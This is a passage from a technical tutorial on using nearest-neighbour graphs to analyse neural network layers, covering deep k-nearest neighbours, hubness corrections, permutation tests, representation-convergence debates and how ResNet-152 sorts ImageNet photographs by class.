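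Recent work combines prediction depth with other measures. *Towards Difficulty-Aware Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) presents a visual tool that shows the votes at every layer and the fraction of neighbours whose label differs from the sample's. It also measures how much human annotators disagree about an image, which helps distinguish images that are hard for everyone from images that are hard only for the network. *Anatomy of a failure* (2026), a study of image models in scientific fields, averages prediction depth (k = 25) with several other difficulty scores, because a researcher using a single score may mistake an unusual subgroup for hard samples. Averaging different scores doesn't replace repeated training, however. Kwok and colleagues found that a combined score varied between runs about as much as the individual scores.

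### Deep k-nearest neighbours

Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, had earlier used neighbours from all layers to make the prediction itself. Their method leaves the trained network unchanged and classifies a new input as follows:

1. At each layer, find the 75 training samples closest to the input by cosine distance.
2. For each possible label, count the neighbours at all layers that have a different label. This count is the label's nonconformity score.
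3. Compute the same score for several hundred held-out samples, using their true labels. These form the calibration set.
4. For each possible label of the new input, find the fraction of calibration scores that are at least as high as its own.
5. Predict the label with the largest fraction. This fraction is the prediction's credibility, and 1 minus the second-largest fraction is its confidence.

In symbols, with Ω_λ as the list of neighbours' labels at layer λ and A as the set of calibration scores, the nonconformity of input x with label j is

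α(x, j) = Σ_λ |{i ∈ Ω_λ : i ≠ j}|

and the fraction for label j is

p_j(x) = |{α ∈ A : α ≥ α(x, j)}| / |A|.

Suppose a network has four layers and an image of a digit has 300 neighbours across them, 270 threes and 30 eights. The nonconformity score is 30 for "three" and 270 for "eight". If 150 of 750 calibration images score 30 or more and none reaches 270, the method predicts "three" with a credibility of 0.20 and a confidence of 1. No other label is plausible, but the image has more disagreeing neighbours than 80% of the calibration images.

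Calibration corrects for neighbours in early layers often being mixed. If most images have 40 disagreeing neighbours at the first layer, another image with 40 is not suspicious. But unlike prediction depth, the score doesn't record which layer the disagreement comes from. Seventy-five disagreeing neighbours at the first layer count as much as 75 at the last, although the second case is far more unusual.

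Papernot and McDaniel tested the method on MNIST, SVHN and GTSRB, a set of traffic sign images. Its accuracy was within 0.3 percentage points of the original network's on all three. They also looked for test images with high credibility for a label other than the dataset's, and found label errors in MNIST and SVHN, including a four labelled as a nine, but none in GTSRB. They showed examples but did not report how many of the flagged images were mislabelled, so it is unclear how much checking the method saves.

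Credibility was low for inputs unlike the training data.

| Training data | Unfamiliar inputs | Average credibility | Average softmax probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Letters | 6% | 33% |
| MNIST | Digits rotated by 45° | 9% | 31% |
| SVHN | Objects and animals | 15% | 52% |
| SVHN | House numbers rotated by 45° | 18% | 33% |

The two columns are not directly comparable, because credibility is often well below 100% for ordinary inputs too. *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors* (Sitawarin and Wagner, 2019) reports an average of 66% on normal MNIST digits in a reimplementation. A fairer test would measure how well each score separates familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. Still, the gap between 66% and 6% suggests that low credibility is a useful warning for inputs such as letters.

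### Deliberately altered images

Papernot and McDaniel also proposed the method as a defence against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause a wrong prediction. Under three standard attacks on MNIST, the network alone classified 27.1%, 0.7% and 0.7% of the altered images correctly, while the neighbour-based method classified 54.9%, 16.8% and 94.4% correctly. But these attacks targeted only the network, and an attacker who knew about the method would also target the neighbours.

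Papernot and McDaniel therefore tried altering images so that their activations at the first layer resembled those of an image from another class. When each pixel could change by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, this succeeded on 19.6% of MNIST images. They argued that many of the successful alterations also made the digit ambiguous to people.

Sitawarin and Wagner designed a stronger attack. Neighbour lists are hard to attack because a training sample is either in the list or not, so small changes to an image usually leave the list unchanged. Sitawarin and Wagner replaced this sharp cut-off with a smooth function of distance, then used gradient descent to move the image closer to samples of the wrong class at all layers at once. With pixel changes of up to 0.2, their attack reduced accuracy on MNIST from 98.83% to 17.44%, while the earlier attack reduced it to 88.91%. With changes of up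 to 0.3, their attack reduced accuracy to zero.

Rejecting every input with a credibility below 0.1 caught many of the altered images, but missed 28% of the successful alterations at the 0.2 limit and 43% at 0.3. It also lowered accuracy on normal digits to 91.15%, counting rejected digits as errors. Some loss is unavoidable, because credibility ranks an input against ordinary samples, and by definition about a tenth of those can fall below 0.1. Sitawarin and Wagner's attack refuted the original robustness claim, but they still considered credibility a better warning than the softmax probability.

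### Neighbours as reasons for a prediction

Papernot and McDaniel suggested that the neighbours also explain a prediction, because a person can look at them. Their example was a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football, which a ResNet trained on ImageNet classified as "basketball". Earlier researchers had cited this as a possible case of racial bias. Of the ten basketball training images closest to the photograph at the last hidden layer, seven showed black players and three showed white players. Many also showed a similar ball in the air.

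Papernot and McDaniel then cropped the football out of the photograph. The prediction changed to "racket", and the ten closest images in that class all showed white tennis players, often on grass. They concluded that the ball had contributed to the original prediction, possibly along with skin colour.

The cropping is much better evidence for this than the neighbours are. The search covered only the predicted class, so the neighbours of a "basketball" prediction were bound to be basketball pictures. They suggested what to test, but the people in them also resembled Obama in skin colour, posture and white clothing. Only cropping out the ball showed that the removed part of the picture mattered, and the crop may also have removed some of the background.

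Deep k-nearest neighbours computes its prediction only from the neighbours' labels and the calibration scores. The original network doesn't use these neighbours to make its prediction, so they are at most indirect evidence of why it produced its output.

One way to close this gap is to replace the network's final classifier with a vote among nearest neighbours. Bolević and colleagues did this for a network that classifies graphs, using NCI1, a dataset of chemical compounds. For each prediction, they found the 50 nearest training compounds, selected and weighted them by non-negative kernel regression, and chose the class with the largest total weight. With the network's best checkpoint at epoch 90, the vote was 82.7% accurate, compared with 77.9% for the usual classifier. With the last training snapshot, however, the vote was generally less accurate. The weights show how much each compound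 contributed to a prediction, but not why the network placed those compounds close together.

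## Checking that a measured change is real

Neighbour lists can change between layers, or differ between studies, for reasons that have little to do with what the network has learned. A few samples may fill most of the lists, or one dataset may be larger than another. Chance can also produce differences, especially when researchers report only the most striking of many comparisons.

### Hubs

A hub is a sample that appears in far more neighbour lists than the average, which is k. Summing each column of the adjacency matrix identifies hubs by counting the lists each sample appears in. At layer 2 of the six-sample example, D appears in four lists and F in none, while the average is two.

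Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010), in *Hubs in Space*, traced hubs to the geometry of high-dimensional data. Suppose points follow a standard normal distribution in 100 dimensions. Nearly all of them are about 10 units from the centre, and any two lie in nearly perpendicular directions from it, so they are about √(10² + 10²) = 14.1 units apart. A point only 8.6 units from the centre is about √(10² + 8.6²) = 13.2 units from a typical point. It is closer to typical points than most other points are, so it appears in many nearest-neighbour lists. In three dimensions, a point at the edge of the cloud has other edge points close by, so a central point doesn't have this advantage.

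To measure how unequal the counts are, Radovanović and colleagues used their skewness,

S = E[(N_k − μ)³] / σ³,

where N_k is the number of lists a sample appears in, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of these counts. Skewness is about 0 when the counts are symmetrical around the mean and large when a few samples have very high counts. With 10,000 random points, k = 5 and Euclidean distance, it rose steeply with the number of dimensions.

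| Dimensions | Uniform distribution | Normal distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 20 | 1.54 | 2.06 |
| 100 | 5.45 | 19.21 |

Skewness depends mainly on the intrinsic dimension. Across 50 real datasets, its rank correlation was 0.80 with intrinsic dimension and 0.62 with the number of coordinates, so a wide layer is not a problem in itself. In data with several clusters, hubs tend to be near the cluster centres.

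High intrinsic dimension alone may not produce hubs. *Hubness Reduction Improves Sentence-BERT Semantic Spaces* (2023) cites the argument that hubs come from steep changes in density, for example at the edge of the data. This fits earlier mathematical results, reviewed by Radovanović and colleagues, that hubs do not appear when points are spread evenly over a torus, which has no edge or centre. Real activations have an edge and a centre, so it is best to count hubs at every layer rather than infer them from the intrinsic dimension.

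At layer 34 of ResNet-152, where the intrinsic dimension peaks, Doimo and colleagues found one image in 75,663 of the 90,000 neighbour lists, about 2,500 times the average of 30. Most of the hubs were plain images, such as dots or blobs on a nearly uniform background. These images appear in so many lists because they sit near the centre of the cloud of data points, while the other photographs are all far from one another. Being in a photograph's list therefore doesn't mean that a plain image looks like that photograph.

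A single hub can noticeably affect a curve. If an image that appears in 75,663 of the 90,000 lists, each with 30 neighbours, dropped out of all of them at the next layer, the average overlap would fall by 75,663 / (90,000 × 30) = 0.028. That is more than half the typical loss of 0.05 between adjacent layers in this network. When hubs cause a dip in overlap, the same few samples typically account for many of the lost neighbours. To check, one can remove the ten samples that appear in the most lists from the dataset, rebuild the lists and see whether the dip remains.

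Besides skewness, a useful summary is the Robin Hood index, the share of places in the neighbour lists that would have to be reassigned for every sample to appear equally often. At layer 2 of the six-sample example, C, D and E together take up four more of the 12 places than their equal share, so the index is 4/12 = 0.33. *Are we describing the same sound?* (2024), a study of how language models represent descriptions of piano playing, treats a skewness above 1 or an index above 0.25 as significant. These cut-offs are conventions, and the largest number of lists that any one sample appears in is often easier to interpret.

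### Correcting for hubs

*Hubness Reduction with Dual Bank Sinkhorn Normalization for Cross-Modal Retrieval* (2025) divides the remedies for hubness into centring and scaling. Centring takes little compute, but it affects only cosine neighbours and can change the score itself. In *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) found that centring and normalising consistently raised the measured similarity between different models, so a centred curve should not be compared with an uncentred one.

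Scaling methods correct each distance for how close the two samples are to everything else. Schnitzer, Flexer and colleagues (2012), in *Local and Global Scaling Reduce Hubs in Space*, tested two of them. Local scaling replaces the distance d(x, y) with

d(x, y) / √(μ_x μ_y),

where μ_x is the average distance from x to its k nearest neighbours. A hub near the centre has a small μ, so dividing by it pushes the hub away from the other samples. Mutual proximity is the fraction of samples j for which both d(x, j) and d(y, j) are larger than d(x, y). It is high only if x and y are each unusually close from the other's point of view, which a hub and a typical sample are not.

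Across 30 datasets, local scaling reduced average skewness from 2.5 to 0.94, and mutual proximity reduced it to 0.29. But local scaling can fail. On a dataset with 100,000 coordinates, it reduced skewness only from 12.9 to 11.7, while mutual proximity reduced it to 1.7. Both methods also made nearest-neighbour classification more accurate on many of the datasets with strong hubs.

Exact mutual proximity needs the distances between all pairs of samples, so the computation grows with the square of the dataset's size. Schnitzer and colleagues also proposed an approximation that uses as few as 30 random samples to estimate the mean and spread of each sample's distances. Its computation grows only in proportion to the dataset's size, but it assumes that the distances are normally distributed. *scikit-hubness* (2019) describes a Python package with exact and approximate versions of these methods.

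The choice of k matters here too. In *Are we describing the same sound?*, a correction with a neighbourhood size of eight made the results worse for smaller k. More importantly, a corrected graph no longer shows which samples are closest in the layer. The plain images really are close to most other photographs at layer 34, so removing them hides a property of the network. It is therefore best to publish the corrected curve alongside the original.

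### The size of the dataset

If k stays fixed while the dataset grows, each neighbour list covers a smaller region around its sample. Two layers or models then have to match in finer detail to get the same score.

Koepke and colleagues measured this effect by comparing DINOv2, an image model, with OpenLLaMA, a language model. They took 1,024 images with captions and searched for their neighbours in increasingly large collections. With k = 10, the overlap fell from 0.135 in a collection of 1,024 pairs to 0.008 in one of 15 million. When k was 1% of the collection, the overlap stayed stable.

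As the collection grew from 1,024 to a million pairs, the average cosine similarity of an image to its nearest neighbour rose from 0.80 to 0.91, and that of a caption from 0.50 to 0.76. In a small collection, both models might match a photograph of a car with the only other car. In a large one, the image model can match it with a car in the same pose, and the language model with a caption about the same make. Most of the neighbours on which the models still agreed in the largest collections were near-duplicates that the researchers had failed to remove.

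The overlap of 0.008 is about 12,000 times the chance level, whereas 0.135 is only 14 times. A multiple of chance can therefore rise more than 800-fold while agreement nearly disappears, so it is a poor way to compare datasets of different sizes.

In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) increased a set of captioned photographs from 256 to 16,384 and measured how quickly overlap at k = 10 fell between two models that process different kinds of data. The change of scale also applies to two layers of one network, but the size of the drop probably doesn't. Pairs of models of the same kind kept an overlap of 0.35 to 0.62 in the larger collections.

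| Pair | Effect of doubling the dataset on overlap |
|---|---|
| Unrelated representations | Falls by 50% |
| Image model and language model | Falls by 33% |
| Two image models | Falls by 14% |
| Two small Pythia language models that differ only in their training seed | Falls by less than 1% |

Adjacent layers have even more in common than two training runs do, because one layer computes its activations from the other's. Their overlap may therefore be nearly flat too, but a layer that merges many different inputs could behave differently. To check, one can take random subsets of several sizes and plot the curve twice, once with k fixed and once with k as a fixed fraction of the subset size.

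The fraction k/N also helps compare published studies. Doimo and colleagues' neighbour lists covered 0.03% of their photographs, whereas a list of ten among 1,024 samples covers 1%, so the second test is about 30 times coarser. Shi and colleagues found that scores at the same fraction were within 4% of each other for k = 10 and k = 100, but differed by up to 19% for k = 1. Matching the fraction therefore works best if k is at least 10.

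### The permutation test

Gröger and colleagues run a permutation test as follows:

1. Compute the overlap between the two representations.
2. Shuffle the samples of one representation, so that each is matched with a random sample in the other, and compute the overlap again. This doesn't require a new search, because shuffling only renumbers the samples in the saved lists.
3. Repeat step 2 many times, for example 200.
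4. Count the shuffled scores that are at least as high as the real one, add 1, and divide by the number of shuffles plus 1. This gives the p-value, which with 200 shuffles can't be lower than 1/201, or about 0.005.
5. Sort all the scores, including the real one, and take the value 95% of the way up as the threshold. With 200 shuffles, this is the 191st of 201.
6. Compute the calibrated score, (s − τ) / (1 − τ), where s is the real score and τ the threshold. If the result is negative, set it to 0.

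Identical neighbour lists still score 1 after calibration, and anything at or below the threshold scores 0.

Calibration hardly changes neighbour overlap, because two random lists of k neighbours share on average a fraction k/(N − 1) of their members, however wide the layers are. CKA's chance level rises with width, because CKA adds up small accidental correlations between coordinates and wider layers have more of them. Shi and colleagues show that this level depends more precisely on the effective number of dimensions over which each layer's activations vary.

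The test assumes that any sample could equally well have been matched with any other. This is false if the dataset contains groups, such as several frames from one video. Gröger and colleagues advise shuffling in a way that preserves the groups.

### Picking the best of many layers

To compare two models, researchers often compute a score for every pair of layers and report the highest. This inflates any score because the highest of many random results is higher than a typical one. Two models with 32 layers each have 1,024 pairs of layers. If the scores were independent and normally distributed, the highest would be about 3.2 standard deviations above the average by chance.

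Searching many pairs of layers for the highest score inflates some measures more than others. With 1,024 samples and k = 10, the chance level of overlap is 0.0098 and the standard deviation is roughly 0.001, so the best of 1,024 pairs would score about 0.013 by chance. The problem is worse for CKA, because the search tends to select layers whose chance level is already high. Gröger and colleagues showed this with models made of pure noise, where the highest CKA rose as they increased the number of layers from 2 to 128.

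They solve this by including the search in the permutation test. For each shuffle, they apply the same new order to all layers of one model, compute the scores for every pair of layers and keep the highest. They compare the real maximum with these shuffled maxima. Using the same order for all layers preserves the similarities between them. Calibrating each pair separately and then taking the maximum does not remove the inflation.

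The same problem arises within a single network if someone looks through a hundred layers and reports the sharpest drop, or tries several values of k and shows the most dramatic curve. A simple safeguard is to choose the layer and k on half of the samples and measure the drop on the other half.

### Is the remaining agreement local or coarse?

Gröger's and Koepke's groups draw different conclusions from such tests about the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. The hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, is that models' representations become more similar as the models improve, even between images and text. Gröger and colleagues tested 204 pairs of image and language models on 1,024 captioned images. CKA's correlation with the language model's ability was 0.86 before calibration and 0.45 after, while that of neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models increasingly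 agree on local neighbourhoods but not on the overall arrangement of the data.

Koepke and colleagues object that these neighbourhoods are not really local. Ten neighbours among 1,024 samples are about 1% of the dataset, which is enough to show that both models group cars with cars, but not that they agree on which cars are most alike. With a million samples and k = 10, the trend towards more agreement in stronger language models disappeared, but it returned when k was 1% of the dataset.

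Their evidence on fine distinctions is less clear-cut than the drop in overlap suggests. In a separate test on ImageNet photographs with long captions, they ranked the pairs of photographs within each class by distance. Agreement between image and language models on these rankings was 77–85% of the agreement between two image models. For rankings over the whole dataset, it was only 51–58%.

In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (September 2026), You, Jang and colleagues argued that whether a measure is local or global matters less than whether it depends on the size of the distances between samples. Neighbour overlap only compares which samples are related, whereas CKA also depends on how far apart they are. As a global counterpart to overlap, they used the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the samples. The fraction of links that two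 models share also increased with model size, even after calibration. When they required the lengths of shared links to match as well, agreement fell sharply both locally and globally.

Shi and colleagues replied to all three groups in October. They found that about 88% of the shared links in the trees connect a sample to its nearest neighbour, so the trees mostly repeat the result for k = 1. They attribute at least part of the drop that Koepke and colleagues found to the change of scale. They also found that calibrating the highest score over all layers can itself reverse a trend in CKA. In one family of language models, this calibration changed the correlation between CKA and model size from 0.68 to −0.85. When the layers were chosen in advance, the trend kept its direction after calibration, so models may still be converging on a similar overall arrangement.

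The results from Gröger's group and Koepke's group are compatible. Image and language models agree on the nearest 1% of samples far more than expected by chance, but they agree on very few of the nearest ten samples out of 15 million. The larger dataset revealed this disagreement by testing a finer scale; it did not create it. It is therefore misleading to call the remaining agreement "local" without stating what fraction of the dataset each neighbour list covers. The same applies to agreement between layers.

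### Why beating chance is not enough

Beating random matching is a very weak test for two layers of the same network, because it doesn't distinguish an ordinary change from an unusual one. In ResNet-152, even the overlap of 0.55 at the sharpest drop is about 1,650 times the chance level, so it would be highly significant in a permutation test. But adjacent layers in a ResNet are bound to share much of their content anyway, because each block adds an update to its input and passes on the sum.

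Hubs alone can also beat chance. Suppose the same ten images each appear in half of the lists at two layers, and all other neighbours are unrelated. On average, a sample shares 10 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.5 neighbours between the layers, which gives an overlap of 0.083 with k = 30. This is 250 times the chance level, although the layers agree only on which images are hubs. A better baseline takes the popularity of each sample into account:

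c = Σⱼ Nˡ(j) Nᵐ(j) / (kN²)

Here Nˡ(j) is the number of neighbour lists that sample j appears in at layer l. If every sample appears k times, the formula gives k/N, which is nearly the usual chance level.

Classes also raise the overlap between layers. If two layers separate classes of 300 photographs perfectly but arrange the photographs within each class at random, the expected overlap between their 30-nearest-neighbour graphs is 30/299, or about 0.10. Shuffling photographs only within their own class gives this higher baseline. An overlap well above it means the two layers also place many of the same photographs within a class close together.

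### Stronger controls

Running the same samples through an untrained copy of the network, with the same design but random weights, shows how much the neighbours change without any learning. Doimo and colleagues did not run this test, which would be particularly useful for ResNet-152. The sharp drop in overlap after layer 142 coincides with the start of a new block of layers, where the network reduces the resolution of its feature maps, and they saw larger changes at the other such boundaries too. Some of the drop may therefore come from the design, though the rise in label agreement at the end of the network is hard to explain without training.

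**Other training seeds.** A curve from one network may not hold for others. Training several copies from different random starting weights shows whether the drop occurs at the same layer each time and how much its size varies. This is usually too expensive for large models, but some model families, such as Pythia, include small models trained from several seeds.

The usual bootstrap works badly here because it draws samples with replacement. Each drawn sample has about one exact duplicate on average, which inflates overlap just as near-duplicates do. It is better to draw subsets without replacement and keep k/N constant, or to keep the full dataset and resample only the samples whose scores go into the average.

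Testing a different kind of sample also helps. Bangachev and colleagues found that the neighbours of common words match more closely between language models and text-embedding models than the neighbours of rare words do. A dataset of rare words could therefore give a lower curve with the same models.

Tiny changes in distance can swap samples near the end of a nearest-neighbour list with samples just outside it. Researchers can measure this effect by adding input noise too small to change the network's predictions, building a second graph at the same layer and computing its overlap with the first. If the two graphs share only 95% of their neighbours, a 95% overlap between that layer and the next is no evidence of reorganisation. For text, they can add the noise to the vectors that the first layer receives.

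A rough formula shows how strong this effect can be. In a cloud with intrinsic dimension d, the number of samples within a given distance grows as the dth power of that distance. If random errors change each distance by a typical fraction ε, the fraction of neighbours that change is about

0.4 × d × ε,

as long as the result is small. Errors of 1% therefore replace about 4% of the neighbours when the intrinsic dimension is 10 and about 20% when it is 50. A dip in overlap where the intrinsic dimension peaks may thus reflect a larger number of near-ties, not a larger change in the network.

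Comparing layers that are further apart helps to distinguish lasting change from near-tied neighbours swapping places. If the same near-ties only swapped back and forth, the overlap with later layers would level off just below 1. In ResNet-152, the overlap falls to 0.5 within 20 to 30 layers, so the small changes add up to a real rearrangement.

**Other values of k and other distances.** A finding that holds for only one k may still be real, but only at that scale. Preprocessing can matter even more. Shi and colleagues measured how the similarity between image models and the BLOOMZ language models changed with the size of the language model. Using the same models and images, they found that the rank correlation between neighbour overlap and size at the middle layers was 0.84 when they clipped extreme values and normalised, but −0.92 when they only normalised.

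### Judging a published curve

- What fraction of the dataset does each neighbour list cover? Do the studies being compared use a similar fraction?
- Did the researchers remove near-duplicates?
- How many lists does the most frequent sample appear in at each layer, and does the curve change without the main hubs?
- Did they choose the layer, k and preprocessing before seeing the result, or test them on separate samples?
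- Does an untrained copy show the same drop?
- Is the drop larger than the change that small input noise produces at the same layer?
- Does it recur with other samples and, where possible, other training seeds?
- Does it survive a different k and a different distance?

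## What the graphs show in image classifiers

Doimo and colleagues found that ResNet-152, a classifier with more than a hundred layers, does most of its sorting of photographs by class in roughly the last ten. Later results are easier to compare with this study than with any other.

The graphs used k = 30 and covered 90,000 photographs in 300 classes. These photographs came from the networks' training data, so label agreement is probably higher than it would be for new photographs.

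### The jump near the output

The first layer of ResNet-152 replaces about 80% of each photograph's neighbours. The neighbours then change slowly, with an overlap of about 0.95 between adjacent layers, until the overlap drops to 0.55 at layer 142. It drops again just before the output, where the network averages each 7 × 7 map into one number. The overlap at this second drop is 0.61 in the 2020 paper but 0.31 in Doimo's later thesis, and Doimo doesn't explain the difference.

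In the slow stretch, half the neighbours are gone after about 20 layers in the network's second stage (which ends at layer 34) and about 30 layers in the third (which ends at layer 142). These are lasting losses of 3.4% and 2.3% per layer, respectively. The third stage has 108 layers, so at a steady rate only about 8% of the neighbours at its start would remain at its end.

This reshuffling brings the photographs hardly any closer to their final neighbours, since overlap with the output is still near zero at layer 142. Overlap with the output and label agreement both climb to more than 0.7 only after that layer. Label agreement at layer 142 is 0.10, already 30 times the chance level, and comes mostly from a minority of photographs whose neighbours are sorted early.

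Even at layer 151, only some photographs have neighbours that are sorted by class. Doimo and colleagues compare this to nucleation, in which a liquid starts to freeze at scattered points before the rest freezes.

### Finding groups without labels

To see which groups form, Doimo and colleagues used density-peak clustering, which builds on the neighbour lists and needs no labels:

1. Estimate the density around each sample i from the distance rᵢ to its kth neighbour: ρᵢ = k / (N ω rᵢᵈ). Here d is the intrinsic dimension and ω the volume of a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions.
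2. Mark a sample as a peak if it is denser than all its k neighbours and no denser sample has it in its own list.
3. Link every other sample to the nearest sample that is denser. Following the links always leads to a peak, and all samples that reach the same peak form a group.
4. Find the saddle between each pair of neighbouring groups, which is the densest point on their border.
5. Merge two groups if the logarithm of a peak's density exceeds that of the saddle by less than 2Z√[(4k + 2) / (k(k + 1))], where Z sets how strict the test is. Repeat until no groups merge.

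With k = 30 and Z = 1.6, a peak counts as a group only if it is at least about 3.2 times as dense as the saddle. This threshold excludes random clumps of photographs.

In the six-sample example with k = 2 and no merging step, layer 1 has two peaks, B and E, and two groups, ABC and DEF. At layer 2, C is the only peak. A links to B, B to D and D to C, so all six samples form one group, even though A and B are still four units from the others. Two samples can't form a separate group when k = 2, because each sample's list of two neighbours must include at least one from outside the pair. For the same reason, groups of fewer than about 30 photographs are easy to miss when k = 30.

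### From light and dark to single classes

| Layer of ResNet-152 | Main density peaks |
|---|---|
| Input | Two, roughly light photographs and dark ones |
| 34 | One |
| 97 | Two, mostly animals and mostly artefacts (man-made objects) |
| 142 | The same two, with 97% of the photographs |
| 145 | Smaller groups, such as spiders, similar breeds of dog and four-wheeled vehicles |
| 148 | More groups, such as birds, ships and buildings, and some single classes, such as piggy banks |
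| 152 | Approximately one per class |

So the network discards the grouping by brightness before it builds one by content. At layer 34, the plain hub images are at the centre of the single mass. A first split into animals and artefacts is natural for ImageNet, since 95% of the photographs in its 1,000 classes show one or the other.

The broad groups remain visible in the final layer. Doimo and colleagues joined the animal peaks into a tree, starting with those separated by the densest saddles. The top split divides mammals from other animals, and lower splits separate groups such as dogs, reptiles, birds and insects. Similar breeds of dog are close together in the tree. The network was trained only on class labels, with no information about how the classes are related.

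*From Logits to Hierarchies* (2024) finds a similar tree, again with two main branches, in the class scores of InternImage, a later ImageNet classifier. Related animals tend to look alike, so neither tree shows that either network represents biological kinship rather than visual similarity.

### How well the groups match the labels

The adjusted Rand index measures how closely a set of groups matches a set of labels. Among all P pairs of samples, let a be the number that are together in both, and b the number that are apart in both. If chance alone would produce n such matches, the index is

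ARI = (a + b − n) / (P − n).

The index is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for random groups. In the six-sample example, A and B are cats and the rest are dogs. The groups ABC and DEF match the labels on 10 of 15 pairs, compared with 7.6 expected by chance, so the index is 2.4/7.4 = 0.32. At layer 2, where all samples form one group, the index falls to 0, while label agreement rises from 0.67 to 0.83. Label agreement can rise while the index falls because it depends only on each sample's nearest neighbours, not on the group boundaries.

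For animals and artefacts in ResNet-152, the index rises to 0.22 by layer 142. If the two groups were equal in size, about 73% of the photographs would be in the right one, so the early groups are quite mixed. The index then drops back to 0, but it would be close to 0 even if the network still separated animals from artefacts. It counts two animals in different groups as a mismatch, so 300 perfect single-class groups would score only about 0.007.

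Over the same layers, the index for the 300 classes rises from 0 to 0.55. Doimo gives approximate values in between and a slightly higher one at the output.

| Layer | 142 | 145 | 148 | 151 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label agreement | 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.83 |
| Adjusted Rand index, 300 classes | 0 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The change is therefore fast for a network of this depth, but it takes more than one layer. Photographs also gain neighbours of their own class before the classes form separate groups. At layer 148, half of a typical photograph's neighbours share its class, but most classes still belong to larger, mixed groups.

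### Why other measures had missed the jump

Earlier studies had found smooth changes between layers, many of them with linear CKA, which also rises steadily in ResNet-152. With K and M as the centred tables of similarities for two layers, the formula is

CKA = tr(KM) / √[tr(KK) tr(MM)]

Here tr(KM) is the sum of the products of matching entries. The tables contain dot products in the linear version and values of a Gaussian kernel of width σ in the Gaussian version. The jump became sharper as Doimo and colleagues reduced σ.

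Linear CKA between two layers can be high even when their overlap is close to zero, as a simplified calculation shows. Suppose a middle layer separates animals from artefacts perfectly, but the photographs within each half differ only slightly and are arranged at random. The output separates all 300 classes, and only 10% of its variance distinguishes animals from artefacts. Linear CKA between the two layers is then about 0.89. Overlap is about 0.0007, because each photograph's 30 nearest neighbours in the middle layer are a random choice from the roughly 45,000 photographs in its half.

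Linear CKA therefore detects the broad arrangement that ResNet-152's middle layers already share with the output, while overlap detects the fine arrangement that appears only at the end, so both descriptions of the network are correct.

*On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (2022) shows that when a single direction accounts for nearly all the variance in each of two layers, linear CKA measures only how well the samples' positions along those directions match. According to *Simplifying Neural Networks During Training* (2026), CKA between consecutive layers is often so uniformly high that its low points are hard to interpret, although they were more informative in ResNets.

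The accuracy of linear probes doesn't jump either. Doimo trained them at different depths of ResNet-152, and their accuracy on the 300 classes rose almost linearly up to layer 151. On animals and artefacts, it levelled off around layer 124. Information about the classes therefore builds up long before it determines which photographs are closest to each other.

The task was also easier for the probes, because Doimo averaged each feature map before training them, which removes information about where an object is in the picture. The graphs used the full maps until the network's own averaging step. Graphs built from averaged maps might show an earlier and more gradual rise.

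### Other networks and simpler images

Doimo found a late rise in ten convolutional networks from the ResNet, VGG, DenseNet and GoogLeNet families. The rise tended to be sharper and closer to the output in deeper networks. The curves went up and down inside the blocks of DenseNets, where many connections skip layers, but they rose steadily when Doimo compared only the layers between blocks.

The thesis also covers AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet competition, and a vision transformer, which divides each picture into patches and processes them as tokens.

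| Network | Rise in label agreement | Label agreement at output | Adjusted Rand index at output |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Abrupt, near the end | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| VGG19 | Abrupt, near the end | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| ResNet-152 | Abrupt, near the end | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| Vision transformer | Gradual, from the first half | 0.75 | about 0.55 |

VGG19 has nearly the same label agreement as ResNet-152 but a much lower adjusted Rand index. In VGG19, about 57,000 of the 90,000 photographs are mostly in large groups that contain several classes. These photographs may still be closest to others of their own class, even though no sparse region separates the classes.

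Doimo examined the density peaks, though not the neighbour overlap, of an untrained ResNet-152, which helps to separate the effects of design from those of training. About 20% of the photographs moved from very large groups to smaller ones at the final averaging step, and a similar share moved at the start of the network, where the resolution also drops sharply. Part of the reshuffling at such steps therefore needs no training. But after layer 142 the untrained network had far fewer groups than the trained one, so the division into classes comes from training.

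The jump also depends on the dataset. Doimo and colleagues trained the same architecture on MNIST digits, on CIFAR-10 and on a harder version of MNIST, with the digits shrunk and moved to random places. On ordinary MNIST, label agreement starts at 0.78 and reaches 1 by layer 34. On the other two datasets, it starts to rise around layer 34 and rises much more smoothly than on ImageNet.

They attribute the difference to ImageNet's many levels of categories, which take more steps to separate. That is plausible, but the datasets also have different numbers of classes, and the networks were trained differently. Training a network on ImageNet photographs grouped into ten broad classes would test the explanation more directly.

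*How deep is deep enough?* (2018) had already found that complex datasets such as CIFAR-10 need some preparatory layers, in which a measure of class separation stays flat or temporarily gets worse.

The jump is easier to see in small neighbourhoods. At k = 300, a photograph's neighbour list can match the labels only if it contains all 299 other members of the class, including the unusual ones. At k = 30, the list can match with only a tenth of the class nearby. The sharp jump therefore describes how small neighbourhoods change, whereas linear CKA's smooth curve reflects the broad arrangement.

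### Vision transformers and training without labels

In the vision transformer, label agreement is already about 0.4 around block 12 of 24. It stays near 0.58 between blocks 15 and 19 and reaches 0.75 at the end. Some density peaks contain mostly one class by the middle of the network. Doimo suggests that this is partly because each block contains several nonlinear layers and partly because the lower intrinsic dimension makes peaks easier to detect.

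How Doimo read the activations may also contribute to the difference between the two networks. For the transformer, the graphs used only the token from which the network predicts the class. This token can summarise the whole image at every block, whereas ResNet-152 has no such summary until its final averaging step. Averaging over all the transformer's tokens would have made the comparison fairer, though still not exact.

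Later work on transformers finds both gradual and sudden changes. *Layer by Layer* (2025) compares five kinds of vision transformer and finds that most build up their features fairly evenly. The exception is a model trained to predict the next patch of an image, much as Image GPT, which Valeriani and colleagues studied, predicts pixels.

*Analyzing Local Representations of Self-supervised Vision Transformers* (2024) uses nearest neighbours to classify patches of street scenes at each layer. Accuracy improves slowly up to layer 8 and then levels off, both for a transformer trained with labels and for DINO, which learns from unlabelled images.

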